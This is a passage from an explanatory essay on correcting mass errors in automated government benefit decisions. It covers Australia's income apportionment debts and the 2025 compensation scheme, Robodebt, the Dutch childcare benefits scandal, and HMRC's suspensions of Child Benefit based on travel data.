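The Ombudsman found instances in which these agencies had been defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and slow. They applied the rules inflexibly, didn't offer reasonable help with claims, and didn't proactively correct large-scale errors. He thought other agencies almost certainly had the same problems, and made five recommendations for changing the guidance. He didn't measure how many worthy claims agencies had refused, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman had already criticised their reluctance "to admit to error or to approve worthy claims" in 2009. An agency that decides claims about its own mistakes has a conflict of interest, and another set of guidelines may not be enough to overcome it.

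### Millions of old debts

Income apportionment is the hardest of these cases to put right because it is so old and large. Australian agencies used this fixed calculation rule from at least the early 1990s until December 2020. It was unlawful in most cases, most clearly from September 2003. It may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and owed by about 3 million people. People have fully repaid 97 percent of these debts, and the average debt is 19 years old.

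Most individual errors were small. In one example in Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, apportionment gives a job seeker a false debt of A$62.70 over two fortnights. When Services Australia recalculated the 409 sampled debts for which it had enough information, 66 percent went down, 31 percent went up and the rest stayed the same. The median change was less than A$100. But in 29 cases, or 7 percent, the person had owed nothing. If the same share held for every debt calculated using apportionment, almost a quarter of a million debts should never have existed.

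Apart from leaving the debts on hold forever, the Department of Social Services compared five options.

| Option | What people would receive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel and refund every debt | Everything they had repaid, about A$4 billion | Refunds many genuine overpayments |
| Recalculate every debt | The exact difference, if they had paid too much | Takes 7.5 to 30 hours per debt |
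| Make the old method lawful | Nothing | Confirms debts that were too high |
| Make it lawful and cancel part of each paused debt | Up to A$200 per debt | Leaves out most people who had already repaid |
| Make it lawful and invite claims | Up to A$600 per debt | Leaves out people who don't apply |

The department had good reason to reject recalculating everything. Its sample suggests that 63 percent of the debts, or about 3.5 million, used apportionment. Even at 7.5 hours each, recalculating those would take 26 million hours, the work of about 15,000 people for a year. They would have to come from the staff who handle current claims.

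The government chose the last option through the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which became law on 4 December 2025. Under Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, a person with a debt below A$200 can get the whole amount back. Others can get A$200 for a debt below A$2,000, A$400 for one below A$5,000, and A$600 for anything larger. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to sue over the use of income apportionment to calculate that debt.

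Suppose three people each paid a debt of A$1,000. Correctly calculated, the first owed A$1,200, the second A$800 and the third nothing. If they all apply, each gets A$200. The first ends up A$400 better off than if the debt had been correct, the second recovers the A$200 she overpaid, and the third still loses A$800. Giving everyone the same amount is a defensible way to handle small errors when the evidence no longer exists, but it is harsh on the few people whose whole debt was wrong.

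It also depends on people applying by 29 January 2027, although the Department of Social Services' guide, *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, allows an extra year in some circumstances. More than half of the debts belong to people who no longer receive payments, and the department thinks most people don't know their debt involved apportionment. Anderson (2025) warned in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025* that 12 months might be too short to reach them. He had earlier suggested that cancelling debts on a large scale might be fairer than years of individual reviews.

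The government could have combined two of the options by taking up to A$200 off each of the about 148,000 debts still unpaid when it paused recovery, and keeping the claims scheme for people who had already repaid. The reductions would not have required a claim or a bank account. Instead, Services Australia began writing to people in June 2026 to restart repayments, giving them four weeks to set up an arrangement, according to its *Information about income apportionment*.

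### Reopening old decisions

Agencies and courts need to treat most old decisions as final at some point, because payslips disappear, employers close, and people plan their lives around decisions they believe are settled. The social services minister argued that recalculating apportionment debts would distress people and take billions of dollars' worth of resources from current services.

The case for treating past decisions as final is weaker when people had no way of knowing about the error. The department argued that apportionment must have been reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades", but few people could have challenged a calculation that nobody had explained to them. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) found no clear justification in the bill's explanatory material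 for making the method lawful retrospectively. It also quotes the charity Anglicare Australia, which said the change "denies people the chance to have their cases properly considered".

Michigan relied on a time limit to defend the lawsuit over seized money. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that the time to give notice of a claim ran from when the state took the money, not from when it sent the fraud notice, which mattered for people who had never seen the notice. A fair time limit for an automated error could start when the agency tells the person about the error, so that the agency can't avoid repayment by staying silent.

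An agency that rolls back a program can also find that it paid some people too much. Suppose the $50 rule also overpaid 5,000 other people by $20 a fortnight, or $200 each over the ten fortnights. If the agency doesn't recover the money, it gives up $1 million, and people who received the correct amount may think that unfair. If it does, 5,000 people who did nothing wrong will each owe $200 that they may have spent long ago.

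Australian law generally requires an agency to waive a debt that arose solely from its own administrative error if the person received the money in good faith, subject to conditions about timing and hardship. The same rule is a sensible starting point for rolling back automated decisions. If the same fault caused Mei to be overpaid one fortnight and underpaid the next, the agency can reasonably offset one against the other. But it shouldn't leave her with a new debt unless she gave false information or must have known that the payment was wrong.

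### Harm that money doesn't repair

A refund of A$1,445 replaces the missing payments, but it comes too late for someone who has already lost their home or gone without food. Anderson said the errors in the job-seeker system probably had a "catastrophic impact" on vulnerable people, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025).

When Justice Jonathan Beach approved the second Robodebt settlement, he thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons died by suicide after receiving robodebt notices. He also criticised officials for being insulated from the consequences of their actions. Under the proposed terms, people close to someone who died can claim only if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

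Dutch authorities placed more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal in care between 2015 and 2021, according to official statistics. Statisticians later found that these families were no more likely to face child protection measures than similar families, so the figures don't show that the scandal caused the placements in general. It may still have caused some of them, and no payment can restore the time those families spent apart.

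A criminal conviction needs a separate remedy. The Australian government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions had been affected by apportionment, and in November 2023 two people convicted in such cases were in custody. Services Australia argues that a prosecution requires evidence of fraud, which doesn't depend on how the agency calculated the debt. That may be true of guilt, but the size of the debt can affect the sentence. Anderson pointed out that prosecutors must prove the material facts beyond reasonable doubt, and that people may have been convicted over money they never received. The claims scheme excludes debts that led to a fraud conviction, so these people have to bring their own appeals. The government could instead recalculate the debt in every such case and send the result to the person and the court.

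### Paying during a dispute

An agency can avoid much of this harm by continuing to pay while it checks. A recent British case gives some idea of what that would cost. After a pilot in 2024, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using travel records on a large scale in August 2025 to look for people still claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. HMRC said these weren't automated decisions, because staff made each suspension, but matching the travel data determined whose cases staff looked at.

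The data showed when people intended to fly but not whether they did. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family lost its benefit after a child had a seizure at the departure gate. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and driven home across the border, where there are no routine passport checks.

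In the pilot, HMRC first checked payroll records to see whether people were still working in Britain. It dropped this check for the wider rollout because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. It also looked at five years of travel rather than one, and sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October and brought back a simpler payroll check. By mid-November the check had led it to restore 5,327 payments automatically, with arrears. These families could have avoided losing any money if HMRC had done the check first. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59 percent of the 23,794 claimants, about 14,000 people, were eligible. It had finished 76 percent of their cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. This was far quicker than the Australian,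 Dutch or Michigan repayments, largely because HMRC knew whose payments it had suspended and how much it had withheld.

To get compensation, people had to show financial loss or distress. HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each, which meant fewer than one in 250 eligible claimants received compensation. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a sign of how claimants had fared, but the number of people paid doesn't show how many others had a loss and never asked for compensation.

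HMRC found another 38 percent of the claims to be fraudulent or incorrect, though some of these claimants may just not have replied. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that in early 2026 HMRC treated 5,600 claimants who hadn't responded as having left the country.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to prove they are eligible before it suspends their payments. At 2025–26 rates, four weeks of Child Benefit was about £104 for one child and £173 for two. If HMRC had done this from the start, it would have paid the roughly 9,000 ineligible claimants an extra £0.9 million to £1.6 million, assuming they had one or two children each. It could then have tried to reclaim the money. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so the extra payments would have cost less than 3 percent of the savings. About 14,000 eligible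 claimants would have had time to reply before they lost any money.

The calculation is less favourable when disputes last longer or the agency is unlikely to recover the money, for instance from someone who really has moved abroad. Continued payment can also hurt a claimant who loses. If Noreen kept her $200 a fortnight during a 12-week dispute and then lost, she would owe $1,200 and need 11 months to repay it at $50 a fortnight. An agency could therefore continue payments by default, tell people what they might owe, and let them choose the lower rate instead. If Noreen wins, as she should, the continued payments will have let her pay her rent during the dispute.
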